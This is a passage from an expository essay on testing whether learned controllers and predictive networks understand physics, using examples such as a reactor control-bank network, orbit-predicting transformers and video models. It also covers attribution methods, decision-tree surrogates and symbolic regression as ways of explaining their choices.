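| World models from choices between goals | Success at goals with many steps | It issues one command per goal |

For the theorem's purposes, the reactor task has an immediate goal, because the network fixes all six numbers before anything moves and only the final power counts. This is true even though a command can have several steps, moving one bank and then the other. Adding a second starting position doesn't change this, because the network still issues only one command from each.

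Still, we can learn more from the network's commands than the theorem on immediate goals implies, because that theorem assumes no prior knowledge of the environment. If we know that the same command always produces the same power, and that the network nearly always hits its target, we can infer each command's effect from its target. Plotting the network's bank 2 movements against their targets would then trace part of that bank's response curve, as long as the timing and speed of the movements stayed similar.

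This would be a partial model of the reactor, and it would leave out the important comparison between banks. When the network moves bank 2 to reach a target, we can't infer from its command what moving bank 1 would have done.

### A model in the behaviour and a model at work

Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An enormous table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem. An engineer could work out every transition probability from the table, but the engineer's procedure would do all the calculation. Under the common-cause criterion, such a table does not count as tacit knowledge of a general rule.

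Conversely, an agent might contain an accurate model but plan badly with it, and so fail at the goals that the procedure relies on. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure could then miss knowledge that a probe of the network's activations would find.

The reactor network offers a concrete case of the difference. Its probabilities over commands contain more information than the one command it issues. By Bayes' rule,

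P(power | command) ∝ P(command | power) × P(power)

The network supplies the first factor on the right, and the training records supply the second. To find out what the network has learned about moving bank 1 by 48 steps, one could give it every possible target and record the probability it assigns to that command for each one. If it has learned its data well, the product of the two factors will peak at the power the movement produces, even if the network would almost always move bank 2 for that target. Someone with access to the probabilities could therefore extract predictions for both banks, including the one the network rarely uses.

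The network never does this calculation when it runs, because it receives only one target. Accurate predictions from this test would be good evidence that its weights contain information about how both banks affect the power, but they would not show whether that information influences which bank the network moves.

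## Generalisation: testing a controller under changed physics

A physical principle and a statistical regularity can lead to the same command in every situation the training records cover. In the original reactor records, for example, "use the steeper bank" and "use bank 2" led to the same command for modest cuts. A useful test therefore has to create situations where the two rules lead to different commands, such as when bank 2 is no longer the steeper one.

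How much a success proves depends on what is new about the situation:

- **A new sample** comes from the same spread of cases as the training records, such as a power target that happens not to appear in them. Success rules out pure recall of individual records, but any regularity that runs through the records still holds.
- **A new range** takes a known quantity beyond its trained values, such as a bank that starts at step 150 after training that only covered steps 60 to 140. A curve that fits the trained range may go wrong here, while the principle still holds.
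- **A new mechanism** changes how the system works, for example through stronger rods or a taller core. Some old regularities are now false, and the controller has to apply what it knows in a new combination.

The 2,000 targets in the main reactor test appear to have been new samples, but Lee and colleagues say that their results do not yet address off-nominal operation.

Models that all do well on new samples from the training conditions can still differ widely under other conditions. *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) trains models on moving bodies subject to a single force (gravity, drag, a spring or a magnetic force), then tests how well they predict accelerations when several forces act at once on fewer bodies. All the models did well with single forces, but errors rose substantially with mixtures, including for several models whose single-force errors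 were very low.

### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict the positions of planets from their elliptical orbits. Newton's law of gravitation explained why the orbits are ellipses and also applied to problems beyond orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict positions would also learn a general law like Newton's.

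They simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect in solar systems that were not in its training data. Its mean squared error a hundred steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

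The next test was the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of the many functions that fit a small set of examples. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future is determined by its state, which consists of relative position, relative velocity and the masses. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each of which assigned numbers to 100 points on orbits according to a simple function of the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset and collected its predictions for other points.

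If the copies extrapolate from the Newtonian state, two points with nearly the same state should receive similar predictions across copies, and points with very different states should not. The researchers compared the results with an oracle, a simple model given the true state as input. The transformer matched the oracle poorly, often giving similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

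For a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the force vectors along the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on its predictions. Newton's formula is m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the transformer's predictions. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. When the oracle learned from the same data, the program recovered Newton's law all five times, so neither the data nor the program caused the transformer's failure.

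Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it lacks Newton's law, because all five samples came from a single fine-tuned network, and a formula search on predictions with no simple pattern may well return a different formula every time.

The test could also be considered unfair, because the force depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet and a heavier one follow practically the same path around a sun. The researchers reduced this problem by including two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion reveals both masses. This transformer did no better on the probe, and its force formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

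Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn what their training task requires. Networks trained on records of games nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned them to reproduce the board, the boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. By analogy, a reactor controller trained to reproduce commands may never have learned to compare the banks.

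### Which transformers learn forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the design of the transformer. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. Symbols for neighbouring positions started out unrelated, and training only partly taught the network which ones were close together. A network that cannot measure distance accurately is unlikely to find an inverse-square law.

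Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not accumulate. Given 100 past positions, the network learned to fit curves well. A linear probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations with an R² of 0.998 (1 is perfect), but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When they restricted the network to the last two positions, the R² rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough in principle because Newton's laws determine the next position from the current position and velocity.

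This result is largely due to the restriction, though, because predicting the third position from only two is almost the same problem as calculating the acceleration, so the network had little else to learn. Every orbit also had the same central mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would perform better in unfamiliar conditions. In their own forecasts, the curve-fitting network was more accurate, so selecting networks for accuracy would have favoured the less Newtonian one.

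*Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) concludes generally that "predictive equivalence is not mechanistic equivalence". It contrasts the generic transformer with a graph network that explicitly represents the bodies and the forces between pairs of them. Researchers have recovered Newton's law from the graph network.

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) later tested a gentler change. It kept the prediction of coordinate symbols but added a second training task, predicting each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this cut the mean squared error of the forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14. It is less clear that the physics was responsible, because a control task using a quantity that isn't conserved had a much higher average error, 2.02, but the angular momentum task gave a lower error than the control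 in only three of the five runs.

Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to predict the direction of the force on ordinary orbits, then tested them with the star's mass doubled, without further training. They scored the directions from −1 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match. Their best version worked with positions relative to the star and had an extra task about how its internal state changes over time. Its score fell from 0.54 to 0.41, while the plain transformer's fell from 0.34 to 0.27. It kept some of its advantage, though these results come from a single training run. But a heavier star pulls harder in the same direction, so we cannot tell from this test whether either network had learned how force depends on mass. The version that forecast ordinary orbits most accurately was not the most accurate on more elongated ones.

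### Coloured balls and closest matches

Video models learn from pictures instead of coordinates. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether such models discover physical laws given enough data. They used a two-dimensional simulator to make videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling along a curve. They trained models with 22 to 310 million weights from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million videos. Each model received the first three frames of a video, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest.

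For the ball at constant speed, the best-trained model had an average speed error of 0.012 on new videos with sizes and speeds inside the training range. This was close to the 0.010 error from measuring speeds in the true videos. Outside that range, the model's error was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. As a mid-sized model's training set grew a hundredfold, its error went from 0.433 to 0.328 and then to 0.358.

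Kang and colleagues then left gaps inside the range of training speeds. A model trained only on very slow and very fast balls tended to speed up or slow down a medium-speed ball until it resembled one of the two groups. When the gap was narrower, the model interpolated correctly. In another experiment, they trained a model only on fast balls, with some videos flipped so that balls moved both left and right. Given a slow ball moving right, the model sometimes made it turn around. The researchers interpret this as imitation of the closest training case, since a slow ball moving right is in some sense close to a ball moving left.

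To find out what counts as "closest" for these models, the researchers compared attributes in pairs. For example, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then started it with a blue ball, and the ball turned into a square. In all 1,400 such tests, the model kept the colour and changed the shape. From most to least likely to be kept, the attributes were colour, size, speed and shape.

The model generalised better to new combinations of familiar objects than to values outside the training range. In a more complex simulator, each scene contained four of eight types of object, which makes 70 possible sets. After the model was trained on six of these sets, human judges rated 67% of its videos of unfamiliar sets as physically wrong. Training on 60 sets reduced this to 10%, although the number of training videos had also increased.

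If a reactor controller worked by closest match, it would respond to an unfamiliar starting position with the commands that suited the most similar position in its training data. It would look competent near that data and probably in small gaps within it. Tests of whether a controller has learned a physical principle should therefore include starting positions outside the trained range.

### Video models in 2026

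Current video generators are far larger and produce much more realistic output. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including Google's Veo 3.1, on pairs of objects whose motions must be related in a fixed way. For example, two blocks of different mass that slide down identical ramps should arrive together, whatever the camera angle or frame rate. No model scored above 0.42 out of 1 for consistency across eight such phenomena, although all scored around 0.8 for visual quality. Larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones.

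In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to what a reactor test needs because they change one physical condition at a time. They gave ten models the same scenes with different gravity, friction or speed, then estimated these values from the motion in the generated videos. The model with the smallest gravity error still made objects move as if gravity were 11.8 m/s² when the prompt specified the Moon's 1.62. Across the ten models, the correlation between requested and measured gravity ranged from −0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.77 for correctly simulated videos. They also tested pairs of scenes on either side of a threshold, such as a book sliding just fast enough to tip over a can, or slightly too slowly. The best model got both scenes right in 42% of the pairs that could be judged. Fine-tuning on simulated videos with systematically varied conditions reduced the errors,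 even for types of interaction not included in the training videos.

*World Models* (2026), a survey from June, concludes that video models capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) complicates this conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned six pretrained video models on simulated lamps hanging from a ceiling during earthquakes, using a training score that did not refer to any physical law. They then tested whether the models reproduced the way a pendulum takes longer over a wide swing than over a narrow one, 7.1% longer at 60° than at 10°. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos. Five of the six models reproduced it when the lamp was released at various angles with no earthquake.

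They did so only after receiving two seconds of earlier motion. From a single still image of a lamp at 60°, just one model produced the right swing, and only in three of four attempts. A model called Hunyuan left the lamp motionless in mid-air, but swung it correctly when given the two seconds of motion. It had evidently learned the dynamics but could not work out the state from one picture. If it had been tested only on still images, its failure would have looked like ignorance of physics.

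These results are compatible with those of Kang and colleagues. The earthquake models had extensive pretraining, and their fine-tuning data covered a wide variety of motion. Networks seem able to learn relations beyond surface patterns when training varies the relevant quantities enough, but a targeted test is needed to tell whether a particular network has done so.

### What a controller can sense

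A controller can respond to a change only if its input reveals the change. Suppose engineers double the strength of bank 1's rods, but nothing in the reactor network's input reflects this. The network issues its whole command before anything moves, so even a controller that understood the physics perfectly would send the same command as before and miss the target. The miss therefore wouldn't show whether the network has learned the physics. The same applies to changing the starting positions in tests of the original models, which never received those positions as input.

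An input can also contain too little information. *PhysResponse* describes an object sliding to a halt on a level surface. Its deceleration is the coefficient of friction multiplied by gravitational acceleration, so neither value can be worked out from the video alone. Kang and colleagues found that their models made mistakes about whether a ball would fit through a gap when the two differed in size by about a pixel.

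A fair test of the reactor network therefore needs four extra numbers in each record: the starting position and the strength of each bank. These numbers must vary in training, because the network can't learn how to use a field that never changes. Only particular combinations should be left out. The network could still fail on unfamiliar positions simply because it has never processed those numbers as starting positions, so it is worth checking first that it can hit targets from there when the bank is chosen for it.

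### Five factors, varied independently

The mirrored-start experiment could not separate the possible explanations because the network had trained on records from both starts, so both tests were only new samples from familiar starts. Even a clean switch of banks would have ruled out only a single habit that ignores the start. Such a switch could result from a separate habit for each start, outcome frequency under the mirrored sampling, a position rule or a calculation of worth.

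A better experiment starts both banks partly inserted, with bank 1 at step 120 and bank 2 at step 100. Either bank can then raise or lower the power, so the controller no longer has to use a particular bank, which could be mistaken for a preference. On the idealised worth curve, a step of bank 1 has 1.5 times the worth of an average step, and a step of bank 2 has 1.94 times. The target is a cut in reactivity equal to 10% of an ordinary bank's total worth, which takes 11 steps of bank 1 or 9 of bank 2.

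The experiment varies five things, each with two settings:

- **Starting position.** The banks start as above or with their positions exchanged.
- **Worth.** The banks are equally strong, or bank 1 is twice as strong.
- **Range of reachable power.** In the training records, one bank ends at positions spread over its whole travel, and the other stays within the 45 steps below its start. The second bank's records cover a smaller range of power, so they are four times as dense within it. Either bank can have the narrow range.
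- **Order of fields.** The command lists bank 1 first or bank 2 first.
- **Decoding rule.** The program always takes the likeliest symbol or samples from the network's probabilities.

The five factors combine to make 32 conditions. The range and the order of fields affect the training records, so they require four training sets. The other three factors can change at test time without retraining. Training several networks on each set would be wise, because results can vary greatly between runs. In the first experiments by Christou and colleagues, the plain transformer's error averaged 1.08 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.64.

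The table shows which bank four kinds of controller would choose. The controller with a fixed habit leaves the bank listed first in place and moves the other, as in the decoding hypothesis. The controller that follows outcome frequency uses whichever bank moved in most of the comparable training records. In the basic condition, the banks are equally strong, bank 1 has the narrow range, the command lists bank 1 first, and the program picks the most likely symbol. Each later row changes one factor.

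| Condition | Fixed habit | Outcome frequency | Position rule | Calculation of worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic condition | Bank 2 | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 2 |
| Positions exchanged | Bank 2 | Bank 1 | **Bank 1** | **Bank 1** |
| Bank 1 twice as strong | Bank 2 | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | **Bank 1** |
| Narrow range for bank 2 instead | Bank 2 | **Bank 2** | Bank 2 | Bank 2 |
| Bank 2 listed first | **Bank 1** | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 2 |
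| Sampling instead of likeliest symbol | **Mixed** | **Bank 1 in 82% of runs** | Bank 2 | Bank 2 |

Bold entries differ from the basic condition, and their pattern is different in every column. Only a calculation of worth responds to rod strength. The position rule responds only to the exchange of positions. The two statistical explanations respond to how the records were sampled or laid out, or how the answer was read from the network, none of which affects the reactor.

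The density formula for outcomes gives the 82% if single-bank records are divided equally between the banks. Bank 1's share is 78% after the banks exchange positions and 71% after its rods are strengthened, so it remains the majority choice in both cases. This is why the range has to be one of the factors. If both banks had the full range, bank 2's share would be 47% with equal rods and 62% with the stronger bank 1. A program that always took the majority choice would then switch from bank 1 to bank 2 when bank 1's rods became stronger, which would look to an engineer like a sensible preference for the more precise bank.

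A controller that really preferred precision would also have to calculate worth, but it would pick the bank with less worth. Its choices would be the reverse of those in the last column and would change in the same rows. The evidence that a controller calculates worth is therefore that its choice responds to rod strength in a way the sampling does not explain, whichever bank it favours.

Real networks will probably mix these patterns, so the result should be reported as the share of runs for each bank in each condition, rather than as a verdict. The training mix alone is not a safe baseline for these shares. *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (Nishi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn to plan motion from demonstrations. Engineers might select the demonstrations so that, for example, travel distances are evenly spread, but small errors typical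 of such models can shift that spread in the motions they generate. Comparing the same network's shares between two conditions is therefore more informative than comparing them with the training mix.

### Learning from a few new records

The method of Vafa and colleagues suggests a second test, which doesn't need a field for rod strength. Engineers double the strength of bank 1 and fine-tune the network on a few records in which that bank starts at step 120. The correct movement for the 10% cut falls from 11 steps to about 6. The engineers then ask the network for the same cut from step 150, a starting position the new records don't cover.

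With the old rods, the cut from step 150 took 21 steps. A network that has memorised the new cases separately will still move the bank 21 steps, while one that has learned to shorten every movement in the same proportion will move it 11. The worth curve gives 13, because the bank no longer travels as far into the steep region. With such limited data, only a network that has connected the new strength to the whole curve should arrive at 13.

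This measures only what the network has learned about distances. Engineers can also test its choice of bank by checking whether its use of bank 1 changes at starts that were not in the new records. The new records should show banks 1 and 2 moving equally often, with similar density near the target, so that the fine-tuning does not itself create a preference.

The same procedure could expose a more sophisticated shortcut, in which a controller multiplies each bank's strength by its closeness to the middle of the core. A controller using this shortcut would pass every row of the table. In a very tall core, however, the steepest part of a strong bank's curve lies beyond the middle. After fine-tuning on a few records from such a core, a controller using the shortcut would still choose the bank nearest the middle, while one that uses the worth curve should choose the bank further in.

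## Reasons: attributions, decision trees and equations that explain a choice

Changing a reactor's physics reveals how a controller's choices depend on its circumstances. An engineer may also want to know why the controller moved bank 2 on one particular occasion, and that question can mean three things:

- Which inputs led the controller to bank 2? It might have been the banks' starting positions or the size of the requested change.
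- What simple rule makes the same choices? It might be "bank 2 for small cuts, bank 1 for large ones".
- What makes bank 2 a good choice physically? In an idealised core, a step near the middle has more worth than a step near the end.

The physical question is about the reactor, and its answer would hold even if the controller had picked the bank by chance. Lee and colleagues answer it by explaining that bank 1, being fully withdrawn, often has to travel further for the same effect. Explaining the network's choice requires evidence about its inputs or its rule. Attributions, the usual tool for studying inputs, score how much each input contributed to an output. The rule is usually studied with a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network.

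### Gradients and Shapley values

The simplest attribution is the gradient, or how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. It can be badly misleading about choices. Suppose a controller computes each bank's worth per step, w₁ and w₂, in multiples of the average step, and moves bank 2 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−10(w₂ − w₁)))

From the usual start, w₂ is 1.94 and w₁ is 0, so the controller is practically certain to move bank 2. A slight change in either worth would barely affect the choice, so both gradients are about 0.00000004. If the banks had equal worth, the gradients would be 2.5. The gradient is therefore tiny when the difference in worth makes the choice most certain.

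Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, but the explanation depends on which baseline the analyst chooses. If the baseline has both banks fully withdrawn, the probability of moving bank 2 rises from 0.5 to 1, and w₂ gets all the credit because w₁ never changes. If the baseline is the mirrored start, the probability rises from 0 to 1, and the two worths get half the credit each.

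Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a payoff fairly among players who had earned it together. In an attribution, the inputs are the players. Let v(S) be the controller's average output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The score of input j is the average amount by which v changes when j becomes known, over every order in which the n inputs could become known:

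score(j) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. With two inputs there are only two orders, so each score is the average of two changes. The scores add up to the actual output minus the average output. Programs that compute these scores often use the name SHAP.

### A habit and a physical rule with the same scores

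An example controller has two inputs, the starting position and the requested change. The start is either the usual one, with bank 2 partly inserted, or the mirrored one, with bank 1 partly inserted. The request is a small or moderate cut, and for either, moving the partly inserted bank takes fewer steps. The output is 1 if the controller moves bank 2 and 0 if it moves bank 1.

One controller follows a physical rule and moves whichever bank is partly inserted. Another moves bank 2 for small cuts and bank 1 for moderate cuts, wherever the banks are. Suppose every small cut in the records begins from the usual start and every moderate cut from the mirrored one, with equal numbers of each. The two controllers then make the same choice in every record.

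For a small cut from the usual start, both controllers output 1. With neither input known, the average output is 0.5. Learning the start raises the average to 1, and learning the request then adds nothing because it follows from the start. In this order, the start is credited with 0.5 and the request with 0. Reversing the order swaps these credits, so each input scores 0.25 on average. The calculation is the same for both controllers.

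The scores separate again as the correlation weakens. Let c be the share of records in which the start and the request are paired as above. For the physical rule, the average output when only the request is known is c, so the start's score is ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − c) and the request's score is ½(c − ½). For the habit, the scores are swapped.

| Share of records with the usual pairing | Physical rule: start / request | Habit: start / request |
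|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 0.50 / 0 | 0 / 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |

Conditional Shapley values fill in an unknown input with values that occur alongside the known inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that two highly correlated inputs can receive similar conditional scores even if the model uses only one of them.

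Interventional Shapley values fill in the unknown input independently of the known ones. In the example, this means also testing each controller on a moderate cut from the usual start and a small cut from the mirrored one. The correlation then no longer affects the scores, which are 0.50 for the start and 0 for the request under the physical rule, and the reverse under the habit.

However, these new combinations may lie outside what the network has learned. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of a model with three inputs, one of which is always the product of the other two. Interventional scores use inputs that break this relation, so they depend on how the model extrapolates to cases that cannot occur. Someone who controls that extrapolation can manipulate the explanation without changing the model's behaviour on real data.

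Researchers still disagree about whether to use interventional or conditional scores. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional scores for nearly every purpose, because conditional ones treat association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional scores in risk management, because they evaluate the model on realistic data. Interventional scores seem better for explaining what made a controller pick a bank, as long as the network has had some training on the input combinations they need.

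The reactor network trained from two starting positions has not had that training. It receives each bank's position as a separate number, but one is always 180 and the other 100. Conditional scores would therefore treat the two numbers as interchangeable. Interventional scores would need the network's output with both banks at 180 or both at 100, and no record began that way.

Even perfect Shapley scores show only which input mattered, not how the controller used it. A controller could choose using a two-entry lookup table, a rule about the distance from the middle of the core, or a full calculation of worth, and the scores would credit the starting positions each time. If all three methods make the same choices in the cases used to calculate the scores, their scores are identical, because the formula uses only inputs and outputs.

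### When the deciding input scores zero

Feature attribution can also have problems when inputs are uncorrelated. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two independent on-off inputs, each equally likely to be on or off. If the first input is on, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is off, the output is 1.5 when the second is on and −0.5 when the second is off.

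Suppose both inputs are on. The first input alone guarantees an output of 1, yet its Shapley score is zero. Learning that it is on raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if the second input is unknown, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if the second is known to be on, and the two changes cancel. The second input scores 0.25, although it makes no difference once the first is on.

An engineer who asks why a controller moved bank 2 usually wants to know what would have to change for it to move bank 1. The zero doesn't answer that, though it could be defended as the right answer to a question about average changes. Létoffé and colleagues recommend a logical definition for such cases. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are, and a contrastive explanation is a smallest set of inputs that could change the output if their values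 were free to vary. In the example, both consist of the first input alone. They also propose a corrected Shapley score based on this definition.

An unneeded input can also get credit in other ways. *Null importance* (2026) analyses scores that measure how much each input contributes to a model's accuracy. An input that adds nothing to the full model can still score above zero, because it helps whenever the input that makes it redundant is missing. For example, a second sensor that duplicates the first would get credit.

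Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result about every attribution method that has two properties. The method's scores must add up to the difference between the output and the average output, and if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each score must depend only on that input's function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user who sees only the scores cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing at simple questions about the model, such as whether raising an input would raise the output. Raising an input with a positive score may not raise the output, and small changes to an input with a score of zero may still affect it.

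The theorem is about whether a method works for every model in the class, so scores may still be informative about a particular network. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times with different inputs.

That advice suits control banks well. There are 32,761 possible pairs of starting positions, and the reactor network takes only milliseconds per command. At 10 milliseconds each, running it on 100 power targets for every pair would take about nine hours. This would map which bank the network picks and when, which is more useful than any set of scores. However, most of those positions would be unlike the ones in its training data.

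### Compressors and turbulent flow

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) applied both kinds of attribution to a controller for a factory's compressed-air system. The system has three compressors, one fixed-speed and two variable-speed, so the controller can often choose between actuators. They trained the controller in a simulator with a reward that penalised energy use, excess pressure and frequent switching. On a representative day from the factory's data, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller.

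Both methods ranked the current air pressure as the most important input in every configuration, and the next forecast of demand came second in most. The compressors' current levels mattered less. Bezold and colleagues also gave the controller hand-built inputs, holding the pressure fixed while raising the forecast from zero to well beyond a single compressor's capacity. The controller's output rose with the forecast, in jumps that looked like more compressors switching on. The researchers conclude that the controller follows the basic physics of the system.

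This is a judgement of plausibility. The sweeps show how the controller responds, but Bezold and colleagues did not test whether changing the compressors' efficiency or any other part of the physics would change that response. The reward also explains part of the pattern, since a controller trained to avoid excess pressure should respond to pressure.

The scores cannot explain why the controller picks one compressor over another, because they apply to the sum of the controller's outputs. If an input raises one compressor's setting by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3, the sum does not change and the input scores zero, even though it has moved load from one compressor to the other. Explaining an actuator preference would require scoring the difference between two outputs. Bezold and colleagues leave the role of the individual compressors to future work.

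They also scored the inputs of a controller after only five rounds of training. The most important input was the level of one compressor, which they put down to noise or the network's random starting weights. They argue that attributions are informative only once a controller is competent. This argument risks being circular if a physically sensible ranking counts as evidence of learning while a strange one counts as evidence of too little training. The strange ranking may have accurately described how a bad controller made its choices.

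*Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning* (2025) uses Shapley values to train a controller rather than explain one. It scores the structures in a turbulent flow by how much they matter to a network's prediction, then uses those scores to reward a reinforcement learning controller. The controller reduced the drag of turbulent flow along a wall by 33.7%, with half the power input of a controller rewarded directly for reducing drag. It also performed best, without retraining, in a faster channel flow and in a different type of flow.

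These results are a real test of the scores, because a misleading map of the flow would have made a poor reward. But the scores describe the prediction network and don't explain why the controller acts as it does. They also depend on what that network predicts. *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction* (2026) compares controllers whose scores come from networks that predict different quantities, such as the flow's velocity or its friction at the wall.

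### Decision trees

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "does bank 2 start below step 140?" To extract one from a policy network, researchers run the network on many cases, record its inputs and choices, and fit a tree to them. The tree's fidelity is the share of new cases in which it agrees with the network.

High fidelity to a sensible rule would be some evidence that the network follows it, but simpler rules must be tested too. In the test from two starting positions, the rule "move the partly inserted bank alone" matches 60% of the reactor network's 4,000 runs. The simpler rule "move bank 2 alone, whatever the positions" matches more, 63%, because that was the most common move from both starts. A tree that also received the requested power would probably match more runs than either rule, since every power increase requires the partly inserted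 bank.

A tree's form depends on which questions the analyst allows. The position rule, for example, always picks the bank nearer to the middle of the core. If each question can cover only one bank's position, the tree has to approximate a diagonal boundary with steps. A tree that divides bank 1's travel into nine bands, each with its own limits for bank 2, has 27 endpoints and matches the controller's choice in about 95% of cases. With 49 bands, it has 147 endpoints and matches in about 99%. If a question can compare the two banks' distances from the middle, a single question is enough.

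In an idealised core with equal banks, a decision tree with a single split on which bank has more worth per step would also reproduce the position rule's choices perfectly, even though that rule never computes worth. Physical terms may therefore appear in a surrogate only because the analyst supplied them.

Decision trees can also describe individual neurons in a network. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) ran small robot controllers, recorded how individual neurons responded, and fitted a tree to predict each neuron's response from the robot's state. Each path through a tree combines conditions, such as a range of angles and a range of speeds, and can be read as a situation the neuron responds to. They also proposed three measures of how neatly a network divides these situations among its neurons.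 On simple control tasks, only one of the three was noticeably associated with shorter explanations. Even a clean tree does not show whether the neuron affects the controller's choice.

Bezold and colleagues caution that readable surrogates may work well only where training data are plentiful. For a controller with two known starting positions, this limit would rule out nearly all the cases where the candidate rules differ.

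### Equations

Symbolic regression, which Vafa and colleagues used to look for Newton's law in a network's predictions, can also turn a controller into a formula. A popular variant, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), fits a coefficient to each term in a library of candidates and discards terms with small coefficients until only a few remain. Suppose the data are a rod's inserted fraction u and its worth per step, and the library contains 1, u, u² and cos(2πu). SINDy would keep 1 and cos(2πu), recovering the idealised formula. Without the cosine, it would need several powers of u, none with an obvious physical meaning.

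SINDy-RL, which Nicholas Zolman and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines this method with reinforcement learning and can fit sparse equations to the system's behaviour, the reward and the controller. Only the equation for the controller is a surrogate for its choices. The equation for the system describes the physics and could be exactly right even if the controller made no use of it. Lee and colleagues list SINDy-RL among the methods that routinely outperform their simplest hand-built controller, and they are still working on a comparison with SINDy-RL on the same reactor scenarios.

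In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) studied how well a fitted equation replaces a network on two standard problems. In one, a controller has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. It loses points at every time step for tilt, speed and effort, so the best possible score is 0. Their deep network averaged −149, but an equation fitted to its actions averaged −1,061. The equation came close to the network only after they tuned its coefficients directly for a better score, which made it a new controller rather than a description of the network.

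They then changed the numerical method that the simulator uses to calculate the motion, keeping the time step and the physics the same.

| Pendulum controller | Average score, training simulator | Average score, other numerical method |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Network with 10 neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Equation fitted to the network, then tuned | −165 | −659 |
| Equation from an earlier study | −150 | −703 |

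The equations performed far worse because some starting points now led to motions that never settle. Cyranka and colleagues searched for such motions and proved that they exist, using arithmetic on intervals wide enough to contain every rounding error. They also proved that another tuned equation could leave a pendulum circling forever even in the simulator used for training, where the equation's average score was respectable.

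The deep networks had some of these faults too, but fewer. On the second problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, Cyranka and colleagues proved that the deep network could wobble indefinitely near the goal, and with a smaller time step their search found runs in which it failed badly. They suggest that controllers with more parameters are more robust. Two small problems are weak evidence for that, but they do show that a short equation can have serious faults despite a good average score. Such an equation takes seconds to read, but to predict the behaviour it produces, one has to combine it with the equations of the system and follow the motion for a long time.

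### Policies written as rules from the start

Fidelity is no longer an issue if the readable rule is itself the controller. In *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020) searched for controllers among short equations and sets of if-then rules, using only existing records and no experiments on the real system during the search. Their first attempt with records of people operating a physical cart and pole produced an equation that balanced the pole. The reactor records could support a similar search.

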